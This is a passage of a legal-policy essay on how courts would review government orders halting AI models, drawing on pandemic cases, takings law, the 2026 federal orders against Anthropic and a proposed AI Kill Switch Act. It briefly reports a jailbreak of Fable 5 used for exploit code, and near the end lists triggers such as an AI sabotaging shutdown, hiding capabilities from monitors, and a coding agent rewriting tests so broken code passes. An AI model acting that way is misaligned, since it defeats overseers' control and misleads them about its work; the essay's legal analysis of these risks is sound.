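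The counts also weight every lawsuit equally, so a suit over one county's mask rule counts as much as the case that ended the national eviction ban. The famous defeats are unrepresentative of the litigation, but they involved some of the largest measures, and a nationwide AI halt would be more like those measures than like a typical local order.

Mok and Posner found signs of ideology in the cases governments lost. Republican appointees were more likely to support claims about guns and property, while Democratic appointees were more likely to support claims about abortion. Mok and Posner argue that courts should defer more to health orders during emergencies. That would reduce the influence of judges' politics, but, as Wiley and Vladeck object, it would also protect orders that officials could not justify. Governments lost a small share of cases, which suggests that ordinary review did not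 stop most officials from acting.

### An AI halt in its first week and its sixth month

Suppose a halt statute lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend AI systems that cause a major failure of the banking system. Payments stop at several large banks, and investigators suspect an AI agent built on a frontier model. The Secretary finds that the statute's condition is met and orders four developers to suspend all similar models. One developer sues within days, arguing that its model had nothing to do with the failure and that the order is arbitrary.

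The developer would probably lose in the first week, because nobody would yet know whether the other models shared the fault, and Alito's reasoning would support a blunt order while investigators found out. The developer might also complain that the Secretary had left a fifth company alone. Kavanaugh wrote in the Nevada case that courts should be "extremely deferential" when a secular business makes that kind of claim. But deference on the facts would not make an improvised halt lawful if the old statute did not authorise it.

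By the sixth month, investigators should know more. If they had traced the failure to one company's model, an order that still covered all four would look hard to justify. Even *Jacobson* allows courts to stop officials who go far beyond what safety requires. The government would have a stronger case if it had narrowed the order, for example by allowing use of the other models outside banking. A statutory time limit could force the government to decide sooner whether to narrow the order.

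The change might still be smaller than it was for churches. Courts do not apply strict scrutiny when an ordinary business challenges an order as arbitrary, and most non-religious challengers lost during the pandemic. The developer would have a stronger claim if the government had halted its model because of opinions in the model's answers. Kavanaugh wrote that even in a crisis a state may not suppress speech for its content, but the developer would first have to persuade the court that the answers were protected speech.

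The comparison with COVID-19 is weakest on evidence. Case counts and deaths were public, and both sides in the worship cases could use them in their arguments. Evidence about an AI system may be classified intelligence, a company's trade secrets or tests whose meaning experts dispute from the start. A judge can examine secret evidence in private, but a developer that cannot see it will struggle to answer it. After six months, the judge might know little more than in the first week. Courts may defer for longer if the government also invokes national security, as it did against Anthropic in June 2026.

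A halt can also keep a developer from gathering the best evidence of whether its model is safe. The diocese could point to months of services without an outbreak, but a developer that has had to switch off its model has no such record. If no more banks fail, the government can say the halt is working, and the developer can say the model was never dangerous. By then the developer may have a newer model, which the original investigation did not cover.

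Congress could deal with some of this in a halt statute. Mello and her colleagues advise health officials to state their evidence clearly and explain why a less burdensome measure would not work, ideally before anyone sues. A statute could require the Secretary to do both within two weeks of an order. It could also let independent testers with security clearances run the suspended model under supervision and report to the court, so that a judge reviewing the halt in its sixth month would have new evidence.

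## Compensation claims over closed businesses

A company that cannot get an emergency order lifted may still sue for the money it lost. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause bars federal, state and local governments from taking private property "for public use, without just compensation". According to the Supreme Court, the clause is meant to stop the government from making a few people bear costs that the whole public should share. Many businesses that had to close in 2020 thought they were bearing such costs, but courts rejected nearly all their claims, while some landlords who could not evict tenants had more success.

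### How courts identify a taking

The government usually has to pay if it occupies or seizes property. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a California rule was a taking because it made farms admit union organisers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. However short the visits, the rule removed the farms' right to keep people out. In *Horne* (2015), the Court required payment for raisins that growers had to hand over to the government, although it accepted that a limit on production might have cost them just as much.

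Owners have a harder case against a rule that only restricts how they use their property. In *Lucas* (1992), which concerned a ban on building houses on two beachfront lots, the Court held that a rule is generally a taking if it removes all economically beneficial use of land. Even a 95% loss does not meet this test. Courts decide most other claims by weighing three factors from *Penn Central* (1978): the economic effect on the owner, how far the rule interferes with the owner's reasonable investment expectations, and the character of the government's action.

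Temporary bans normally fall under the *Penn Central* balance too. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), landowners argued that a planning agency's 32-month ban on most building around Lake Tahoe had deprived them of all use of their land for that period. The Court refused to treat the 32 months as a separate piece of property, because land regains its value when a ban ends. But it suggested that bans of more than a year might deserve special scepticism.

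### Why most closure claims failed

Columbus, Mississippi, closed tanning salons and many other businesses from March 21 to May 9, 2020. One salon, Golden Glow, told the mayor that customers could tan without contact with staff, but the city made no exception. Writing for the Fifth Circuit in *Golden Glow Tanning Salon, Incorporated v. City of Columbus, Mississippi*, Judge Jones (2022) doubted that such closures had been worth the economic damage but ruled against the salon. The city had not sent anyone onto the property, so *Cedar Point* did not apply, and the salon had not shown that the closure made the whole property worthless. The salon had also not argued the *Penn Central* balancing test in the trial court, so the appeals court would not consider it. The ruling therefore leaves open how that test, which best fits a temporary closure, would apply.

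Michigan's gyms stayed closed for about six months. A gym company sued the state in state court, and a trial judge let the claim proceed, but the Michigan Court of Appeals ordered judgment for the state in March 2022. The state had argued that six months without customers did not remove all productive use of the property, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *The Gym 24/7 Fitness, LLC v. Michigan*. The Michigan Supreme Court's earlier ruling against Governor Whitmer's emergency powers did not change the result, as Legal Newsline reported in *Fitness studio loses appeal for compensation over Gov. Whitmer's Covid shutdown*.

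In August 2024 the Michigan Supreme Court voted 5–2 to leave the decision in place (CBS News, *Michigan Supreme Court says businesses can't get state compensation over COVID closures*). The US Supreme Court refused to hear the case in June 2025, which does not mean the justices agreed with the result (Mealey's, *Supreme Court Will Not Review Michigan Takings Case Stemming From COVID Shutdowns*, 2025).

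Other businesses lost before any appeals court decided whether their closure was a taking. The Eleventh Amendment generally protects states, but not cities, from private lawsuits in federal court, which is why the Fifth Circuit could rule on Golden Glow's claim. The owners of several Michigan bowling alleys and roller rinks sued state officials in federal court over closures totalling more than seven months. They argued that Whitmer had lost her immunity because she acted without legal authority.

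Judge Clay rejected this argument in *Skatemore, Inc. v. Whitmer* (2022). Whitmer had relied on laws then in force, and even if she had lacked authority, a federal court could not order the state treasury to pay on that ground. The owners could not recover from the officials personally either, because no clear precedent established that pandemic closures could be takings. Clay cited more than two dozen decisions, most of which rejected similar claims. The owners could still have sued in Michigan's courts, where the gyms lost.

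A developer could bring a takings claim over a federal AI halt in the Court of Federal Claims. State immunity does not cover the federal government, which has agreed under the Tucker Act to face such claims there. If a governor ordered the halt, the developer would normally have to sue in state court.

### Eviction bans and closed beaches

Minnesota's eviction ban stopped landlords from removing most tenants, including many who had broken their leases. Heights Apartments alleged that one tenant who paid no rent ran a car and boat repair shop on the property, and that others held parties that drove paying neighbours away. Judge Erickson (2022), in *Heights Apartments, LLC v. Walz*, held for the Eighth Circuit that the company had plausibly claimed that the state committed a physical taking by making it house tenants it would otherwise have removed. Erickson also accepted a *Penn Central* claim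 as an alternative, partly because no landlord could have expected a ban so broad and long.

Heights still lost its federal lawsuit. The Eighth Circuit held in *Heights Apartments, LLC v. Tim Walz* (2024) that the state was immune because Heights had not shown that Minnesota's courts were closed to its claim. The Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, had rejected a claim over Seattle's eviction ban, partly because landlords could still evict tenants in some circumstances. The Supreme Court declined to review that ruling, according to the National Apartment Association's *Supreme Court Declines Review of Seattle COVID Eviction Ban Takings Claim*.

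Some Florida landowners succeeded against Walton County, which had closed private as well as public beaches, kept owners off their own land and sent officials onto it to enforce the closure. Judge Lagoa (2025), in *Alford v. Walton County*, held for the Eleventh Circuit that this was a physical taking. Columbus, by contrast, had only stopped Golden Glow from serving customers. Lagoa wrote that there is "no COVID exception to the Takings Clause" (quoted in Byrne, *Keep Off the Beach*, 2025). The trial court now has to decide how much the county owes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Landowners Revive Takings Suit Over Private Beach Closures* (2025).

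### An unlawful order that may still be a taking

Landlords sought compensation for the federal eviction ban. The government argued that the ban was not a taking by the United States because the CDC had no authority to impose it, and officials who act without authority cannot make the United States liable. The Court of Federal Claims agreed and dismissed the case.

The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for such claims, reversed that decision 2–1 in August 2024. The opinions are in the Solicitor General's *United States v. Darby Development Company, Inc* (2025), a request for more time to seek Supreme Court review. Judge Sharon Prost wrote that even an unlawful order can bind the government if officials act in good faith within the normal scope of their duties and Congress has not prohibited what they do. She held that the eviction ban met this test, partly because controlling disease was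 the CDC's job and Congress had extended the ban instead of forbidding it. Prost wrote that, under the government's theory, officials could occupy a property, resist removal for months, and then refuse to pay "because they had no business being there in the first place".

Judge Timothy Dyk replied in dissent that only Congress can commit public money, and that the Supreme Court had for more than a century refused compensation for unauthorised takings. In *Hooe* (1910), an agency rented a building without its basement but used the basement anyway, and the owners could not recover more than the rent Congress had approved. Prost answered that Congress had set an explicit limit in *Hooe* but not in the CDC's case. Dyk also warned that the eviction ban could cost the government more than $50 billion, and said the landlords should have asked a court to stop the ban instead of waiting almost a year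 to sue for money.

The wording of Dyk's precedents plainly supports his rule, and Prost has to distinguish several of them on their facts. But Dyk's point about an injunction is weak, because the landlords who won in May 2021 waited until late August for relief under the stay, and an order to stop the ban could not repay them for those months. Judge Raymond Chen thought Prost had followed precedent correctly, but he called Dyk's reading reasonable too and said the Supreme Court should settle the question.

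The Supreme Court did not get the chance to review this case. The Federal Circuit refused to rehear it in June 2025, and the government let its final deadline for a Supreme Court petition pass on November 3. Poist (2025), writing for the National Apartment Association in *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry's Moratorium Lawsuit Win*, expected the case to return to the Court of Federal Claims and the parties to negotiate a damages formula. The association describes the ruling as a finding that the ban was an illegal taking, but the appeals court held only that the landlords had stated a valid claim.

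*Darby* makes it financially riskier to improvise a halt under an old statute. A court could find that the statute did not authorise the order, and the government could then owe money for the weeks the order was in force if the developer also showed a taking. A halt statute would make the order easier to defend because Congress would clearly have authorised it. But the developer would then not need Prost's theory to seek compensation, because the government could no longer argue that the order was unauthorised.

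### A 60-day stop and an order to destroy the model

Suppose a developer's only frontier model brings in $6 million a day and costs $2 million a day to run. The developer saves the running cost when the service is off, so each day of suspension costs it $4 million. The developer expects to replace the model in 540 days, so the model is worth about $2.16 billion until then, ignoring interest. After an attack on hospital computers, the Secretary of Commerce suspends the service for 60 days under a halt statute.

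The developer loses $240 million, or 11% of the model's value. If it loses another $300 million because customers switch to rivals, the loss rises to 25%. An order to delete every copy of the model's weights would cost the developer the full $2.16 billion.

| Test | 60-day stop | Order to destroy the model |
|---|---|---|
| Physical taking | Unlikely unless officials occupy the data centre or take the weights | Strong claim if officials seize the weights; uncertain if the developer deletes them |
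| Total loss (*Lucas*) | Fails, since at least 75% of the value remains | The loss is total, but the test may cover only land |
| Temporary restriction (*Tahoe-Sierra*) | Points to the *Penn Central* balance | Does not apply to a permanent loss |
| *Penn Central* balance | Probably favours the government | Depends heavily on whether this model was dangerous |

How officials carry out the order could matter as much as its cost. If the developer switches off its service, the case resembles Golden Glow's. If officials occupy the data centre for two months to make sure it stays off, the developer could cite the Florida beach case, although *Cedar Point* allows many ordinary safety inspections. The government would face the strongest claim if it took the weights and used the model itself, much as it took the growers' raisins.

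Destroying the model would be a total loss, but *Lucas* was about land. The Court said in that case that owners of other property should expect that new rules might make it worthless, because states have traditionally controlled commerce closely. In *Horne*, it held that this reasoning does not excuse the government from paying when it seizes goods. An order that makes a developer delete its own weights falls between a rule that makes property worthless and a seizure.

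Even a temporary stop could do permanent damage, because an AI model soon becomes obsolete, while the land around Lake Tahoe was still there after the 32-month moratorium. An 18-month suspension would outlast this model's useful life and cause the developer about the same loss as destroying it. The government would answer that the developer's other property counts too. In *Heights*, the court measured the loss against all the company's rental homes, so a developer that earned most of its income from other products would appear to have lost much less.

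A halt statute passed before the developer trained the model would weaken the developer's claim, because the developer would have invested knowing that the government might suspend the service. But the claim could still succeed. Heights completed its purchase of the buildings a few days after Minnesota's first eviction order, and Erickson said the timing did not matter to Heights's *Penn Central* claim.

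Evidence of danger would probably help the government most. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia order owners to cut down cedar trees that carried a disease harmful to nearby apple orchards, without paying them for the trees' value. Destroying a model that had guided the hospital attackers would be similar, but destroying one company's model as a precaution after a rival's model had guided them would look more like making that company pay for everyone's safety.

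Courts have not settled how far protecting the public excuses the government from paying compensation. In its petition in *reVamped LLC v. City of Pipestone* (2026), the company asked the Supreme Court to reject a blanket exception for such "police power" measures. The Court declined to hear the case on May 26, according to its docket, *No. 25-1177* (2026), and in June the company asked it to reconsider.

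Even if the developer won, it might not recover all its losses. In *Mitchell v. United States* (1925), the Court refused to compensate landowners for the business they lost when the government took their land. The government could cite that decision to contest the $300 million claimed for lost customers.

### Whether to promise compensation in advance

Congress could leave these questions to the courts or write a compensation clause into a halt statute. Compensation would be fair if officials stop a safe model while they investigate a dangerous one, since one company would lose money for the public's benefit. Developers who expected payment would also have less reason to hide early signs of danger or fight a short suspension.

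A compensation clause could also make a halt harder to block. In the 1952 steel case, the Supreme Court declined to make the mill owners seek payment later instead of an injunction, partly because its precedents cast doubt on payment for an unlawful seizure and because their losses would be hard to measure. A clear right to payment and a fixed formula would address both concerns. The government could then argue that a developer's losses were not irreparable, though a court could still strike down an order the statute did not authorise.

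The main objection to compensation is that taxpayers would be paying for losses that businesses usually bear under the Constitution. Fully compensating ten developers like the one in the example would cost $2.4 billion for 60 days, before counting lost customers. Taxpayers might also be paying a company for a danger it had created. The prospect of paying compensation might also make officials hesitate to act in an emergency. Judge Dyk similarly warned in *Darby* that the risk of liability would discourage legitimate programmes.

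Congress could instead state that nobody will receive compensation, and Prost accepted that this can prevent a claim against the Treasury. But if the halt was a taking, the developer could then ask a court to block the halt, which in an emergency is worse for the government than paying compensation later. Setting a very low payment would not solve the problem either, because the Supreme Court held in 1893 that courts decide what compensation is just.

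A narrow compensation clause seems better than full compensation or none. It could require the government to pay for a model it seized or destroyed without showing that that particular model was dangerous. For long suspensions, it could cover ongoing costs such as salaries and data-centre leases, but exclude developers that had broken their safety duties or whose models had caused the emergency. If those costs were $1 million a day and payment began on day 31, the developer in the example would receive $30 million for a 60-day suspension.

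Congress would also need to provide the money and a quick way to pay it. Prost observed that if the pandemic rental aid had reached unpaid landlords, they might have had little left to sue over.

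## The 2026 federal orders against Anthropic

In 2026 federal officials twice restricted Anthropic's models under laws that Congress had passed in 2010 and 2018, before such models existed. In March the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, excluded the company from its supply chain. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all customers. Only the June order stopped anyone outside government work from using a model.

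### Eighteen days in June

On the afternoon of Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter, a Commerce Department notice that immediately imposes an export licence requirement on one named company. Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees in the United States. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

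The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way to make a model do what its safeguards should prevent. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, and that the administration turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about.

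Anthropic also reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same results. If so, restricting only Anthropic's models would have done little to keep the technique from attackers. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, which gives Anthropic's account some outside support.

On June 26 Commerce relaxed the controls on Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees. It withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the jailbreak in over 99% of cases. It had also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future releases. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the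 withdrawal letter gave no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

### Two narrow provisions and a worldwide order

Bloomberg published the June 12 letter four days after Anthropic received it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains the two authorities Commerce cited. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The second, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, is a Commerce regulation that lets the department's export-control bureau tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports if there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

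A model that can find and exploit software flaws is plausibly the kind of emerging technology the 2018 act covers. The regulation is a poorer fit because it concerns particular countries, while the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for its concern about foreign intelligence services. But it calls a licence requirement for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, "without precedent". Just Security notes that Commerce had regularly used such letters to restrict semiconductor exports to particular buyers in China.

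The order even cut off the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models. A challenger could compare this with the OSHA vaccine rule, which applied the same requirements to lifeguards and meatpackers. The government could reply that a ban limited to a few countries would be easy to evade, because a Chinese intelligence officer can pose online as a Canadian customer. That is a reasonable argument for checking identities, but a weaker one for cutting off a British government laboratory whose staff Anthropic could identify.

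### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Most customers send prompts to a model and receive answers, while the model stays on servers run by the developer or a cloud company. Under the export regulations, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States has made a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Commerce's order against ordinary users in the United States therefore depended on whether letting someone use a model "releases" it. For users abroad, it depended on whether the model had left the country.

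Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the government's authority was "facially plausible". He considered the model's weights the clearest case, because anyone who has them can run a copy, but only some Anthropic employees had access to them. For other users, he suggested that the government might treat dangerous answers as controlled technology, since the regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items such as tools for cyberattacks. He doubted that remote use was itself an export. To justify a ban on all foreign access, the government would therefore also have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous answers.

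Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. The export-control bureau said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. The essay also objects to the theory about dangerous answers, because Commerce restricted the models themselves without identifying any category of answers or any controlled item that the answers would help someone make.

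The government's best reply relies on distillation, in which a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek copy its models' abilities this way. The essay compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the version a computer runs. That is difficult but possible, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison is imperfect, because distillation seems to be common and may transfer much of what makes a model valuable. But it shows that the regulations do not treat every way of obtaining a technology as a release of it.

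Commerce's own record also counts against the order. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. One chamber's vote in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, but it suggests that many legislators thought Commerce lacked this power.

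The government could have tried IEEPA instead, the emergency law it used to impose the tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down in February. The Treasury already uses IEEPA to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But the law forbids controls on "informational materials", and a developer could argue that this covers a model's answers.

### The customer lawsuit and the pandemic tests

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23. Its product relied on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority and asked the court to set the order aside. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).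 Anthropic was not a party to the suit and said it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter.

Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued. A withdrawal like this usually leaves nothing for an injunction to stop. But a defendant that stops voluntarily must show that it clearly will not resume, and Legion could argue that Commerce had expressly reserved the right to act again.

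A court would first ask whether the statute covers the June order, the same test that defeated the eviction ban and the student-debt plan. The three advisory opinions would help a challenger on this point, much as the Food and Drug Administration's past denials of power over tobacco helped the cigarette companies. An executive order of June 2, ten days before the letter, would also help, because in it the president disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models.

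The major questions doctrine would probably matter less, because the order covered only two products of one company. A challenger would do better to argue that "export" and "release" do not ordinarily include answering a prompt. That argument would be strongest against applying the order to ordinary users and weakest against applying it to employees who handled the weights.

Judges would probably defer to the government on how dangerous the jailbreak was, especially in the first week. The 2018 act also exempts Commerce's export decisions from most ordinary review of agency action. A challenger would therefore have to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, and could not just argue that the order was unreasonable.

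Even a challenger with a strong case would have struggled to get a ruling in time. When Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's orders in March, a California judge took 17 days to grant an injunction, which was quick for a case of that size. At the same pace, an injunction against the June order would have come a day before Commerce lifted it.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain designations

The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth demanded the right to use it for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

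The formal orders were narrower. On March 4 Anthropic received two letters designating it a supply-chain risk, one under 10 U.S.C. 3252 and the other under 41 U.S.C. 4713. The designations kept it from supplying the department directly or as a subcontractor. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026), the government told the California court that military contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers. The orders governed what the military would buy, so they were not AI halts.

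Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that the law behind section 4713 sends challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation and the February announcements in a federal trial court in San Francisco.

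| Order | What it restricted | Outcome by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Section 3252 designation | Anthropic's sales for military national security systems | Ruled unlawful on August 27 |
| Section 4713 designation | Anthropic's sales to the department and use of Claude in its contractors' military work | Upheld 2–1 on September 25; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |
| Commerce letter | Foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Withdrawn on June 30 |

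### Why the California judge ruled for Anthropic

On March 26, Judge Rita Lin blocked the section 3252 designation and the February announcements, finding that Anthropic was likely to win. On August 27, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

Lin's statutory ground was the closest to the pandemic cases. Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system, or maliciously add unwanted functions to it. Lin read this as covering secret attacks, whereas Anthropic had openly refused a contract term. Nothing suggested that it planned sabotage. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with the company.

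The department had also skipped steps the law required. Hegseth declared that no less intrusive measure would work, but nothing in the record showed that officials had considered one. Department rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Instead, it came from Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

Lin held that the government violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. In his memo, Michael cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. Lin also found that the security rationale was a pretext. Before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security. The day after the designation, Michael wrote to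 Anthropic that a contract was "very close".

Finally, Lin held that Anthropic should have received notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access or change a model running on the military's systems, so a hearing could have corrected the mistake. Lin accepted that officials may act first in a real emergency, and the same principle would apply to an AI halt. If, as Sacks said, the administration had already asked Anthropic to fix the flaw, it would have had trouble claiming in June that it had no time to give notice.

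A company that wins on procedure may still not get an order lifted. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit held that the government should have given Hesai notice before labelling it a Chinese military company, but left the label in place while officials reconsidered. Lin set aside the section 3252 designation because she had also found that it violated the statute.

Anthropic lost its claim that the president had no power to order every agency to stop using its products, the one claim it lost. The claim relied on the Supreme Court's 1952 decision against the seizure of the steel mills. Lin rejected it because Anthropic mentioned procurement laws only in passing and did not argue that the president had violated a particular one. A developer fighting a presidential AI halt would need to identify the limit the president had exceeded.

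### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government

On April 8, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case continued. The judges called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and did not say who was likely to win. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer irreparable harm, since it had no way to recover its losses from the government. But they thought this "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" mattered less than letting the military choose its AI supplier during an armed conflict.

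An order like the June letter would change that balance because it also harms customers who have no dispute with the government. The judges counted Anthropic's losses as irreparable only because the company could not recover them, which is another reason to put a compensation clause in a halt statute.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for finding that Claude's continued use in its systems was a national security risk covered by the statute (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority also found that Hegseth had acted within the statute and the Constitution, because weighing the risks of a new technology was part of his job (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Judge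 Karen Henderson dissented. On the free-speech claim, the headline of Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) attributes the designation to Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms, not its speech.

The two rulings do not formally conflict, because they concern different statutes, but Lin and the D.C. Circuit majority viewed the dispute very differently. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the military to buy from someone else, which Lin's ruling allowed, but a weaker reason to label the supplier a potential saboteur.

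Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the D.C. Circuit majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words pointed to different threats. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

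### Deference when no one can fully predict a model

The judges drew opposite conclusions from the fact that nobody can fully predict how a large AI model will behave. At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, Rao called Claude a "fundamental black box" and Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Both suggested that unpredictability, combined with the department's distrust of Anthropic, could justify the designation. Lin noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so unpredictability could not explain why it had singled out Anthropic.

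Lin's reasoning is a safer basis for a law that lets officials stop a model. If unpredictability and official distrust were enough, a law that required only a "risk" to national security could apply to almost any frontier model, and officials could choose which company to stop. Judges could still defer to experts on how a particular model behaved in tests, while requiring evidence of a danger beyond what all frontier models share.

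The D.C. Circuit's ruling may also do little to help the government defend an AI halt. In April the judges stressed that they did not want to manage how the military obtained its technology in wartime. Suspending an order like the June letter would only let a company keep serving its other customers, and the military could still choose its suppliers. But the government could cite the ruling for the broader principle that judges should rarely second-guess officials about the risks of a new technology. Anthropic's petition for rehearing therefore matters to other AI developers, including those that sell nothing to the Pentagon.

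## An AI shutdown bill tested clause by clause

Rep. Ted Lieu's office says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's models in June 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act would expressly authorize the Secretary of Homeland Security to order such a shutdown. An order under the Act would be much easier to defend in court than the June order, but some of the Act's definitions are too loose, and it sets no time limit on an order.

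### Who could order what

The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down completely. After consulting Commerce and intelligence officials, the Secretary could order a developer, through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), to take any of these steps.

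The Secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred outside testing. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
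- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It applies to a company only if the company operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

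A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and usage data, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied, which CISA then checks. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days from the order to petition the D.C. Circuit.

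A company could face fines of up to $2 million a day for violating the bill's ordinary duties and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. The Secretary must give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before imposing a fine, and can also ask the Attorney General to sue.

### How the bill does on six tests

| Test | What the bill provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clear remedy | Names shutdown and three milder actions | Strong for running models; says nothing about training |
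| Agency mission | Adds the task to the Homeland Security Act | Strong |
| Trigger | Four kinds of incident, two of them vague | Mixed |
| Breadth | One company per order, but officials redefine the covered companies and systems every year | Mixed |
| Duration | No expiry date | Weak |
| Review | Reconsideration, then the D.C. Circuit | Mixed |

By naming specific actions, the bill avoids the unclear remedy that defeated the student-debt plan. The Secretary may order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which "may include" the listed steps and so leaves room for others, such as slowing a model down or disabling one of its abilities. The bill mentions both elsewhere, so a court would probably allow them. The proportionality requirement also gives a company a credible argument against a full shutdown when suspending a few accounts would be enough. Because the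 company must preserve the weights, the Secretary could not order it to destroy the model, which avoids one of the harder compensation disputes.

The trigger is less carefully drafted. Officials can investigate whether a system killed ten people, but "loss of control" could cover a very wide range of behavior. The bill gives examples, but they do not limit the definition. One is a system that disobeys instructions in a context relating to critical infrastructure or "another high-stakes context", a phrase the bill does not define. Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to fix a program, and the agent instead rewrites the tests so that the broken program passes. The agent has pursued an unintended goal, so the Secretary could claim that a covered incident had occurred even though nobody was harmed.

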